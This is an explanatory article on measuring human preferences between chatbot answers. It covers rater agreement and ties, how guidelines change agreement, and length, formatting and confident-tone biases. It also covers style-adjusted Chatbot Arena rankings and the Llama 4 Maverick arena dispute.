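Evaluators also need a rule for ties, because it affects measured agreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), raters could state no preference between two answers, and they did so in about 20% of choices. Two raters gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs, but agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either winner. Banning ties will give a third figure, because raters who would have called a tie must then pick a side, more or less at random if they see no difference.

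### Choosing between answers or scoring each one

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether comparing two answers produces better data than scoring them one at a time. They gave 33 computer science graduate students a one-hour training session and deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality". The study used 720 prompts with two answers each, half from a collection about helpfulness and half from one about harmlessness. Each student scored single answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same answers in pairs. Two students judged each item.

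| | Scores turned into a preference | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict from both raters | 54% | 59% |
| Same verdict, or at least one saw no difference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format is clearly more reliable, and their kappas are nearly equal. Direct choice produces higher agreement if only identical verdicts count as agreement, while separate scores produce higher agreement if a tie counts as agreeing with any verdict.

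The same student's verdicts in the two formats matched on only 60% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.50. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things. The students may instead have been inconsistent, like the rater in the last section who could predict their own earlier choices only 60% of the time. Separating these explanations would have required some students to repeat the same format. If their repeat choices had also matched on about 60% of pairs, the change of format would have made no difference.

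The study also found that students rarely disagreed strongly on the same items in both formats. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25, where 1 means the sets are identical. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that few items are inherently ambiguous and that disagreement comes mostly from the task and the raters. But they label an item as disputed based on only two people's ratings, and two people can easily agree by chance on a contentious item or differ by accident on a clear one. If strong disagreement fell on items at random, the overlap would be about 0.11. Because the observed overlap is higher, some items may really be harder, and having so few raters may hide part of that effect.

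Popp and colleagues compared more formats with far fewer people. They took the best and the worst text from each of four models and assigned five participants to each of four methods. One group scored the texts from 1 to 5, another answered yes-or-no questions about them, a third chose the best and worst of four, and a fourth compared all 28 possible pairs. GPT-4 ranked first overall and Mistral's model ranked last under every method. Luminous ranked ahead of Llama 2 in paired comparisons but behind it under the other three methods.

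With five people per method, a swap in the middle could easily be chance, and Popp and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about the models. Their account of how the work felt is more useful. Paired comparison took an average of 61 minutes, against 26 for scoring. Three of the five people doing paired comparison found it tedious or exhausting, and some began skimming texts that looked alike. Skimming probably makes raters rely more on what they can see at a glance. A real evaluation can limit this by giving each rater fewer pairs. The Fraunhofer design did not allow that because it required every pair to be judged on every quality.

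### How a guideline can raise agreement

When raters disagree, the natural response is to write a clearer guideline. This works, sometimes for the wrong reason.

Suppose two chatbots answer cooking questions, and 60% of raters prefer the shorter answer on every prompt. Two raters then agree 52% of the time. Now the evaluator adds a rule that the more detailed answer wins, and 95% of raters follow it while the rest still choose the shorter one. Agreement rises to 90.5%. If each chatbot writes the shorter answer half the time, kappa rises from 0.04, barely above chance, to 0.81, which is "almost perfect" on the usual scale. Agreement rises because raters are applying the evaluator's rule, and the shorter answer now loses nearly every time even though most of them prefer it.

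Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a case in which UCLA researchers sorted television programs into categories of violence and concentrated on getting high agreement. They got it, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Footage of people being hit by swings and footballs presumably meets a strict definition of violence, though few viewers would call it that or group the two shows together.

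Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, tested the idea experimentally. Twelve of the researchers worked in six pairs, each acting as a separate research group. All six pairs started with the same one-line definitions of three qualities of a chatbot's reply: whether it was appropriate, how much information it contained and how human it seemed. The pairs rated replies from 1 to 5, met for 30 minutes to discuss the cases they had rated differently, and then rated again.

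Groups 1 and 2 had to repeat the same 50 items until their average kappa passed 0.7, and then do the same with 50 new ones. Both groups succeeded, although their agreement dropped when they switched to the new items, which suggests that some of what they had agreed on applied only to the old ones. The other four groups moved to new items every round, and none reached 0.7.

Members of a group agreed more with each other than with members of another group because each group had developed its own scoring rules, as recordings of their meetings show. For information content, group 1 went by how specific a reply was, while group 2 counted sentences and checked whether the facts were right. Groups 3 and 6 gave a short, generic reply a low score, while groups 4 and 5 gave it at least a 3 if it was relevant. Groups 3 and 6 ignored the context when scoring humanlikeness, so a reply that merely copied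 a line from the conversation could score high. Groups 4 and 5 took the context into account and scored such a reply low. Each of these rules is defensible, and Lee and colleagues compare them to common law, where each country's courts build up their own precedents.

The groups differed less on appropriateness, where they had less to invent because they already shared the concept. Each independently defined it as a reply making sense in context.

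Lee and colleagues then gave each group's written guidelines to crowdworkers, who rated the same 400 replies. The table shows kappa for pairs of workers using the same guidelines and for pairs using different ones.

| | Appropriateness | Information | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using group 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both using group 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
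| One using each | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guidelines, average of groups 3 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average of groups 3 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

On average, workers agreed more when they had the same guidelines, but the difference was modest and had exceptions. On appropriateness, workers using group 5's guidelines agreed with workers using group 6's at 0.57, more than workers within either group agreed with each other. Groups 4 and 5 had written similar rules about information and humanlikeness, yet workers using one group's rules agreed with workers using the other's at only 0.17 and 0.22, no better than the average for groups with different rules. The evidence that guidelines make groups disagree is therefore stronger for the researchers, who had debated the rules in person, than for the workers, who had only read them.

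The table also shows that a qualifying test guarantees little. All of these workers had matched the researchers' ratings on a trial task with an average kappa above 0.7. Some probably passed by luck, since the team estimated that a kappa based on 50 items can be off by 0.1 in either direction. An error of that size is too small to explain a fall to 0.09, so attention or memory of the rules must also have declined.

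Lee and colleagues warn against treating reliability as a sign of validity. Their results support this warning, but it applies less clearly to side-by-side tests. Their raters scored single replies on abstract qualities, so the guidelines had to define a scale. Asking which of two answers is better requires less definition, which leaves groups less to differ about unless evaluators add rules to raise the agreement score.

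### Disagreement as error, and disagreement as information

Whether to add those rules depends on what the evaluator thinks disagreement is.

On one view, one answer is better and raters disagree because some of them miss it, either because they are tired or careless or because nobody explained the task. The remedies are then training, clearer guidelines, majority votes, and discarding items on which people can't agree. This view has considerable merit. Some raters do overlook false claims that others catch, which is a mistake rather than a difference of opinion. Contradictory labels also make training data harder to learn from.

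Discarding items deserves more suspicion than the other remedies, because removing the largest disagreements raises an agreement score whether the discarded ratings were mistakes or sincere opinions. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs on which raters were three or four points apart on a five-point preference scale, 13% of the total, and weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. They take the increase as a sign of high-quality data.

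On the other view, evaluators can learn something about people from disagreement. Users differ in what they know and want, and a majority vote hides what the minority prefers. Evaluators who hold this view keep every rater's answer, recruit widely, and keep instructions short so that raters apply their own standards. The weakness is that they can mistake carelessness for a real difference of opinion. Kraus and Kroll broadly hold this view, but they criticize the extreme version that treats every rating as equally valid, because any set of ratings contains some mistakes.

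Kraus and Kroll propose deciding by the type of task, using a scale from earlier work on content analysis. When a task asks about something anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is error. When raters must recognize a pattern that a guideline can largely define, such as what an image shows, some disagreement is reasonable. The last type of task asks raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience, as in deciding whether a remark is sexist. For these tasks, Kraus and Kroll advise relying on concepts people already have and warn against trying to define those concepts exhaustively.

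The type of a side-by-side evaluation depends on the prompt. If a user asks how many jelly beans are left in a jar, one answer is wrong and a rater who prefers it has made a mistake. If the user asks for a story about a repentant dragon, a guideline on which story is better would replace the rater's taste with its writer's. Many prompts are a mixture. Both answers about the wine-stained jumper might be correct, in which case preferring the short one or the careful one is a matter of taste. But if one of them recommended boiling water, it would be worse whatever the rater's taste.

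How much raters should be told also depends on the purpose of the test. A developer checking whether answers comply with a written safety policy should train raters to apply the policy consistently. But if the developer wants to claim that people prefer its chatbot, every rule that overrides raters' preferences weakens the claim. Meta's helpfulness test was of this second kind. For such a test, it is better to train raters to notice mistakes, let them weigh length, tone and detail as they like, and accept the lower agreement score.

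Evaluators can also check which kind of disagreement they have. Besides asking the same raters again, they can give raters more time or a chance to look things up, which should make careless errors rarer. If they know who gave which rating, they can test whether the remaining differences correlate with raters' traits, such as age or expertise. Of the four datasets Jha tried, HelpSteer2 was unusable because its public files give only combined scores, and PRISM was unusable because only one person rated each conversation.

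## How length and formatting change preferences

Suppose the longer answer about the wine-stained jumper also has a numbered list. Every rater will see the length and the list immediately, but only raters who know something about wool or look it up can tell whether the advice would save the jumper.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) found, consistent with this account, that raters, who included crowdworkers, experts and language models, judged answers with factual errors less harshly than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy and other qualities separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, improved the language models' evaluations, especially on accuracy, but didn't significantly improve the crowdworkers'. A crowdworker who misses an error in an overall comparison will probably also miss it when asked about accuracy separately. The preference against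 short answers is harder to interpret, because a short answer may have left out something useful.

A slight preference for longer answers matters most when two answers are otherwise close. If extra length adds 0.2 to the quality gap in the Bradley–Terry model, raters who would have split evenly choose the longer answer 55% of the time. If 90% would have chosen it already, the share rises only to 92%. This preference can also reverse the result of a whole evaluation, since a system with longer answers that would have won 48% of comparisons wins 53%.

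### When the longer answer is better

Longer answers often deserve to win. The longer answer about the jumper included a warning that hot water shrinks wool, and a rater who prefers it for that warning is responding to its content. If the extra words had only repeated the question and wished the user luck with the stain, they would have been padding, and a preference for that answer would be a style effect.

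Formatting is harder to classify. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a table makes it easier to compare phones, even if the words stay the same. Meta asked its raters which answer was more helpful, and a clear layout does help. But headings and bold text can also make a thin answer look organized. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to measure the usefulness of the whole answer, including its formatting, or only its content.

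People also differ in how much they want to read. Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common reason for disagreement between raters in both of their datasets. When some raters favor long answers and others favor short ones, agreement falls, but the win rate changes only if one group is larger or has stronger preferences.

### Changing only the style

The most direct way to measure a style effect is to write two versions of an answer that differ only in style and ask raters which they prefer. This works fairly well for formatting, because an evaluator can add headings and lists without changing the content.

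In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran a small test of formatting with 30 pairs of answers. Each pair had one version in plain prose and one in markdown, typed symbols that a chat window turns into headings, bullet points and bold text. Two raters, Soumik and a volunteer, chose the version they would rather read and use. They saw the formatting as a user would, and the order was shuffled separately for each rater.

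The two raters chose the markdown version in 34 of 60 verdicts (57%), one on 19 of the 30 pairs and the other on 15. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 44% and 70%. That range includes a mild preference for prose, no preference and a strong preference for markdown. An evaluator would need about 400 independent verdicts for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 57% from an even split.

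The two raters agreed on 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik takes this as a sign that the choice is ambiguous for human readers, which may be true, but two raters are too few to show it. The raters could also see which version had the formatting, even though the sides were shuffled, and one of them knew what the study was testing.

A third volunteer picked the first answer on all 30 pairs, and Soumik left those verdicts out. Because the order was random, the picks split almost evenly, with 14 for markdown and 16 for prose. Including these verdicts would have lowered the overall rate to 53%.

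Four of the five language models that Soumik tested on the same pairs chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time. Although the study is small, this result is a reason not to use language models to estimate human preferences about formatting.

Length is harder to change by itself, because extra words usually add information or make the answer worse. Soumik's larger dataset, which only language models judged, included 50 pairs meant to have the same content at different lengths. A language model wrote the longer versions, but 16 of the 50 came out shorter than the originals. When an expansion succeeds, the experiment measures how much judges like padding, and can't show whether raters are right to prefer a chatbot whose answers are longer because they contain more information.

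### Estimating the effect from existing votes

The alternative is to leave the answers alone and look for a pattern in a large number of votes. Evaluators do this by adding a style term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + style weight × style gap

The odds are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that it loses, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The style gap measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than its opponent's. A computer finds the strengths and the style weight that together best fit the votes. With several style features, each has its own gap and weight.

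Suppose system A wins 58% of comparisons with system B, its answers are longer by one unit, and the style weight is 0.2.

1. The log-odds of winning are ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32.
2. The style term contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
3. Subtracting it leaves a strength gap of 0.12.
4. The logistic function turns 0.12 back into a probability of 53%.

The style-adjusted win rate of 53% estimates how often A would win if the two answers were equally long. The adjustment removes more than half of A's lead over an even split.

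The weight comes from comparing votes on the same two systems across prompts where the style gap between their answers differs. Suppose system A's answer is one unit longer than system B's on some prompts, equally long on others, and one unit shorter on the rest. If A wins 58% of the votes in the first group, 53% in the second and 48% in the third, the best-fitting weight is about 0.2. If A won by the same margin in all three groups, the votes would provide no evidence of a length effect.

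A weight is an average over raters. A weight of 0.2 could mean that every rater slightly prefers longer answers, or that 55% of raters always choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers and the other 45% always choose the shorter one.

### The weights in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote between anonymous chatbots. The research group LMSYS started it, and it later became a company, called first LMArena and then Arena. In August 2024 the site added the style term to its ranking method, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains.

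LMSYS measured each answer's length in tokens and counted its headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature, it calculated the gap between two answers as the difference between their values divided by the sum. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalized the gaps, so one unit is presumably a standard deviation, or roughly a typical gap.

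LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated the analysis in April 2025 with emoji and tone added to the model. The table gives the weights from both analyses. Its middle column comes from a version of the 2024 analysis that left out length.

| Feature | August 2024 | August 2024, length left out | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
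| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | – | −0.004 |

Length matters far more than any kind of formatting. Between two equally strong chatbots, an answer that is one unit longer has a 56% chance of winning, based on a weight of 0.249 for length. One extra unit of lists raises the chance from 50% to only 50.8%, and one extra unit each of lists, headings and bold text raises it to 51.8%.

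Formatting looks more important in the middle column because that model has no length term. Long answers tend to have more formatting, so the formatting weights include some of the effect of length. The three formatting weights add up to 0.211 without a length term and 0.074 with one, so a study that compared formatted and plain answers without accounting for length would exaggerate the effect of formatting about threefold.

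The emoji weight is practically zero, but people may still not be indifferent to emoji. Answers full of them usually sound cheerful, so the tone terms in the same model may have absorbed their appeal.

The length weight hardly changed between the two analyses, even though the chatbots on the site had changed. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, also describes the style weights as fairly stable over time.

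A weight of 0.249 is large compared with the gaps between leading chatbots. Arena reports strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so one unit of length corresponds to 43 points. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's public ranking code, includes an example ranking without style adjustment in which only 37 points separate second place from tenth. A chatbot whose answers were consistently one unit longer than its rivals' could therefore gain several places from length alone.

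### How the rankings moved

Adjusting for style changed some ranks a lot and others not at all. The table shows a selection from the overall ranking of August 2024. Models can share a rank when the votes don't clearly separate them.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
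| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Afterwards, GPT-4o mini was seven places behind it and Grok-2 mini was fourteen behind. In LMSYS's table, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on difficult prompts, although LMSYS also lists it among the models that rose substantially.

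A second group of human raters gave similar results a year later. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people using the company's chat application sometimes saw two answers and could choose one or mark both as good or both as bad, which counted as a tie. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If the sides are interchangeable, the remaining 13% were ties.

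These percentages reflect more than length. A gap of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, and an answer that much shorter may have answered only part of the prompt. The longer answers may also have come from stronger models more often. Raters still preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers in Scale AI's regression, which accounts for differences between models.

When Scale AI adjusted for length, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Adjusting for formatting instead raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because its answers often lacked markdown. Scale AI had chosen to use the raw output and not ask for formatting, so part of o3's low rank was due to that choice. With all the adjustments combined, o3 was ninth again.

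### When the adjustment removes real quality

The regression can't separate a preference for length from a preference for content that makes answers longer. Suppose raters care only about useful points, like the warning about hot water, and not about length. Each extra useful point adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning and makes the answer one unit longer. The regression will then produce a length weight of 0.2, because longer answers win more often.

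If system A wins 58% of comparisons with system B because its answers contain one more useful point on average, the adjustment will lower its win rate to 53%, even though raters preferred A entirely for its content. The adjusted figure shows how often A would win if it left out the extra point, so it isn't a fairer measure of A's quality.

LMSYS acknowledges that length can be confounded with correctness. For example, when a question needs reasoning, an answer that explains its steps is both longer and more likely to be right. Measuring correctness separately and adding it to the statistical model would help, but nobody has done so for most arena prompts. LMSYS planned randomized trials to find out how much of the association between style and preference is due to style itself.

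The adjustment can also be too small. If a chatbot rambles when it doesn't know the answer, its longest answers will often be its worst. Raters may still prefer longer answers, but the poor content will partly offset this preference, so the estimated weight on length will be too low.

Scale AI's third adjustment, for loading time, shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as style. Raters preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may unconsciously take a wait as a sign of careful thought, or that something unmeasured may explain the pattern. But some models are slow because they work through a problem before answering, which can make the answer better. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. If thinking had improved its answers, the adjustment partly penalized it for giving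 better ones. Scale AI found that thinking improved answers mainly on harder prompts, which were a minority.

The right weight may also depend on the task, so a single weight could be too large for some kinds of prompts and too small for others. In August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena noticed that style had different effects on answers based on web searches. It made the unadjusted ranking the default for those answers while it studied the effects.

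For ordinary text, Arena has kept the adjustment. Arena's *FAQ* describes a Bradley–Terry model with added terms for style, and *Chatbot Arena*, a page on the independent tracking site LLM Reference, lists the style-adjusted ranking as the default view in late October 2026. Arena now also uses the same technique for other influences. In May 2026 it started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that raters in these chats favored the answer on the left, and that models did better when the same company's model had written the earlier turns, so it added a term for each effect.

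Whether to adjust a win rate at all depends on its purpose. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* that when a language model stands in for human raters, removing a feature can move the model further from human preferences if people value that feature too. Similarly, if people like longer answers, the unadjusted win rate better predicts which chatbot they will choose. The adjusted rate is more useful for comparing systems apart from how much they write, provided that little of the content depends on length. Publishing both rates, along with the average length of each system's answers, lets readers see how much the results depend on the adjustment.

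### Style and length in the Llama 2 test

Touvron and colleagues noticed that when both answers to a factual question were correct, raters sometimes chose Llama 2-Chat's for its style. They don't say how often this happened, and they did not adjust their win rates for style.

Style alone could easily give one chatbot a lead over another that is equally accurate. Suppose two chatbots each answer 90% of factual questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Both will be right on 81% of questions, and exactly one will be right on 18%. Suppose also that raters always choose the correct answer when only one is correct, but choose chatbot A for its style on 60% of the questions both get right. If they split evenly when both are wrong, A will win 58% of comparisons. As chatbots make fewer mistakes, raters will decide more comparisons on something other than accuracy.

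Touvron and colleagues also checked whether Llama 2-Chat's win rate changed with the number of words and found no trend. This is weak evidence about the effect of answer length, because they counted the words in the prompt and the answers together. A 20-word prompt with answers of 400 and 80 words totals 500 words, as does a 300-word conversation followed by two 100-word answers. The check treats these cases as the same, although a difference in answer length could sway the rater only in the first.

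The check would also miss a length effect that was the same at every word count. If Llama 2-Chat's answers were always 30% longer than ChatGPT's, and raters liked that, its win rate would be higher overall but show no trend. A better check would sort the comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers.

Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT was small enough that an ordinary adjustment for length could remove it. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons and lost 32.5%, a lead of ln(36 / 32.5) = 0.10 in log-odds. If Meta's raters had responded to length as Chatbot Arena's did in 2024, answers only 0.4 units longer on average would account for the whole lead. This estimate is rough because Meta's raters and prompts were different from Chatbot Arena's, and Llama 2-Chat's answers may not have been longer at all.

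### The Llama 4 version in the arena

Llama 2-Chat's style may have helped it by accident, but in April 2025 Meta entered a model in Chatbot Arena that it had deliberately tuned for conversation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces LMArena's statement about the dispute that followed, and another page on his blog has the launch announcement by Meta's head of generative AI.

When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a new downloadable model, it mentioned that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 in the arena. That score put the experimental version second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But people could not download that version, and some researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the ranking.

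LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in these, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its rules.

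The version that Meta released ranked 32nd when the site added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

The two versions were trained differently, so the 30-place gap may reflect differences in substance as well as style. The style-adjusted ranking is better evidence of style's effect because it compares the experimental version with its rivals after allowing for style. In LMArena's April 2025 analysis, that version dropped when the company adjusted for length, formatting, emoji and tone together, while Claude 3.7, whose style was plainer, rose. This suggests style gave the experimental version some of its lead. Knowing the size of its length advantage would help to show how much, because the emoji weight was close to zero and the formatting weights were small.

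Raters still liked the experimental version of Maverick after its first days in the arena. It ranked ninth in the unadjusted example in *Arena-Rank*, which uses votes from mid-April to late July 2025. More votes could make that rank more precise, but they couldn't remove an advantage that came from a preference many raters shared. The rank was also a poor guide to the version of Maverick that people could download, which differed from the one those raters had liked.

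## How a confident tone changes raters' judgments

A chatbot can tell someone with a wine-stained wool jumper that hot water will shrink it, or that hot water might. The advice is nearly the same, but a rater who knows nothing about wool may take the firmer wording as a sign that the answer is right.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo ran an early controlled test of how a confident tone affects raters. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, they added one of four hidden instructions. One told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, and another to be authoritative and persuasive. A third asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms.

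The study used 1,500 answers, judged by three groups of crowdworkers with no members in common. One group scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, the second marked whether it contained any of seven kinds of error, and the third rated how assertive and how complex it was. Telling a model to sound confident might also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true rate.

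### What the crowdworkers missed

The table shows how often crowdworkers and researchers marked an answer as factually wrong or as misrepresenting something in the user's request. It excludes refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Request misrepresented: crowdworkers | Request misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
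| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers missed a larger share of the factual errors in assertive answers than in ordinary or cautious ones. Assuming every error they marked was real, which gives the highest possible rates, they caught about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers, over half in cautious answers and under a tenth in assertive ones.

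These raters had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but few could have done much checking. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median pay across the study was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes, including reading the prompt and both answers.

The researchers' percentages come from few answers, apparently 12 errors in 59 ordinary answers, 6 in 48 cautious ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The gap between the researchers' and crowdworkers' percentages was 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. It was 6 points wider for assertive answers than for ordinary ones, which could easily be chance. So the study gives reasonable evidence that the gap differs between cautious and assertive answers, but little evidence that extra assertiveness fools people more than a chatbot's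 ordinary tone does.

### Was it the tone?

Besides changing the tone, the hidden instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results and say that including them doesn't change the conclusions much. But the remaining cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find.

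Some of the cautious answers were also worse answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction replied that it knew little about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin. Under the assertive instruction, the same model gave a recipe for sloe gin. A rater who preferred the sloe gin recipe wasn't necessarily reacting to its confident tone.

Using the researchers as the experts is also a problem, because they knew what they were testing and could usually tell from an answer's tone which instruction had produced it. If they looked harder for mistakes in assertive answers, they would have found more of them. But this can't explain why crowdworkers marked factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones. It is hard to believe that cautious answers really contained three times as many.

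### Bad answers seem less factual

An earlier experiment in the study suggests a different reason for those figures. It used 900 answers and no instructions about tone, and Hosking and colleagues added some pairs in which one answer belonged to a different prompt. For example, a request for a description of a bicycle might get a recipe for sloe gin. The recipe would be irrelevant, but its facts would still be true, and raters were told to judge facts regardless of the request.

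Raters correctly marked these mismatched answers as less relevant. They also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, though not as more repetitive. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters' first impression of the whole answer affects how they judge its parts.

The same thing may have happened to the cautious answers, which got the lowest quality scores. If raters disliked these answers for being vague, they may have reported some factual errors that didn't exist. The result would then reflect prejudice against answers that seem weak as well as trust in confident ones. The cautious answer would lose a side-by-side test either way, but the two biases need different remedies. Teaching raters to distrust confident wording won't stop them from finding imaginary mistakes in an answer they dislike.

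Checking for specific errors also affects raters' overall scores. Raters who had just worked through the list of errors gave quality scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of raters who never saw the list. Asking about accuracy before overall preference may therefore produce a different win rate than asking for the preference alone.

### Accuracy, assertiveness and overall quality

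Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had a much smaller effect, which the researchers take as a sign that a single score hides these failures.

The regression probably understates how much people care about facts, because the error labels came from crowdworkers, who missed most factual errors and may have flagged some that weren't there. Such noisy labels make any link between errors and quality look weaker. Refusals are easier to spot, so their labels are more reliable and their estimated effect is less distorted. The regression still shows that factual errors will lower a win rate only slightly if raters judge as these did, whether because they don't notice the errors or because they don't mind them.

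Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. The high correlation for assertiveness may arise because good answers strike people as assertive, rather than because an assertive tone raises the score. This is especially plausible because the question asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and an answer that explains how to make sloe gin is more persuasive than one that doesn't, whatever its tone. The hidden instructions are a better test of cause and effect, and the instruction to be assertive raised quality scores only slightly.

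Raters in the study saw answers in pairs but scored each one separately and didn't choose a winner, so the results don't show how often a confident answer would win.

The five models included a smaller version of Llama 2-Chat than the one Meta compared with ChatGPT. At the same quality score, raters found it more assertive than Cohere's model Command. Hosking and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may increase assertiveness faster than quality. They call the evidence preliminary because the two models' training differed in ways they couldn't compare directly. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere. If Llama 2-Chat was also more assertive than ChatGPT, its tone may have helped it win some comparisons in Meta's test, but Touvron and colleagues didn't measure tone.

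### Complicated language

Complex language seems to do less to hide factual errors. Crowdworkers reported them at about the same rate in simple answers (5.1%) and complex ones (4.4%), and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. But crowdworkers did miss repetition in complex answers, marking it in 3.2% of them, while the researchers marked it in 15.2%.

A later experiment also gives little evidence that jargon impresses people. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. In their jargon example, a sentence about keeping a healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across jargon, vagueness, flattery, length and lists, the average correlation between having more of the feature and winning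 was −0.12, so people slightly preferred answers with less of it.

In ordinary training data, however, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. Both results make sense if technical terms usually come with more knowledge of the subject. The advantage disappears when a model adds the terms without the knowledge.

### Confident wording in newer models

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) avoided the main problem with the hidden instructions by changing only a few words. Each of 800 crowdworkers read one model's explanation of why the behavior in a picture and its caption was acceptable or not. The team had planted an error in most of the explanations and randomly assigned each explanation a hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt") tone.

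| Wording | Said the reasoning contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People were about ten percentage points less likely to report an error when the wording was confident than when it was hedged. Some of that drop may be fewer false alarms, because the reporting rates seem to include explanations without an error. The rates are too low to come only from explanations with planted errors, given how often people detected those errors (39% for a missing step, 69% for a contradiction and 66% for an invented detail).

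Park and colleagues found no significant effect on agreement or trust, but their study was too small to detect the expected effect. People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict by 0.8 points more than people who spotted it. If confident wording makes another 10 people in 100 miss the error, average agreement should rise by about 0.08 points. The hedged and confident rows happen to differ by this amount, which is well within the margin of error. An effect of this size could still matter when raters compare two closely matched answers.

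Votes from Chatbot Arena also slightly favor confident answers. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model label which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared those labels with people's votes. Their score is kappa multiplied by the share of pairs to which the label applies. It was 0.10 for making more confident statements and −0.05 for admitting limits or uncertainty, compared with 0.16 for length and 0.17 for formatting. If the confidence label had applied to every pair, a score of 0.10 would mean that the more confident answer won 55% of the time.

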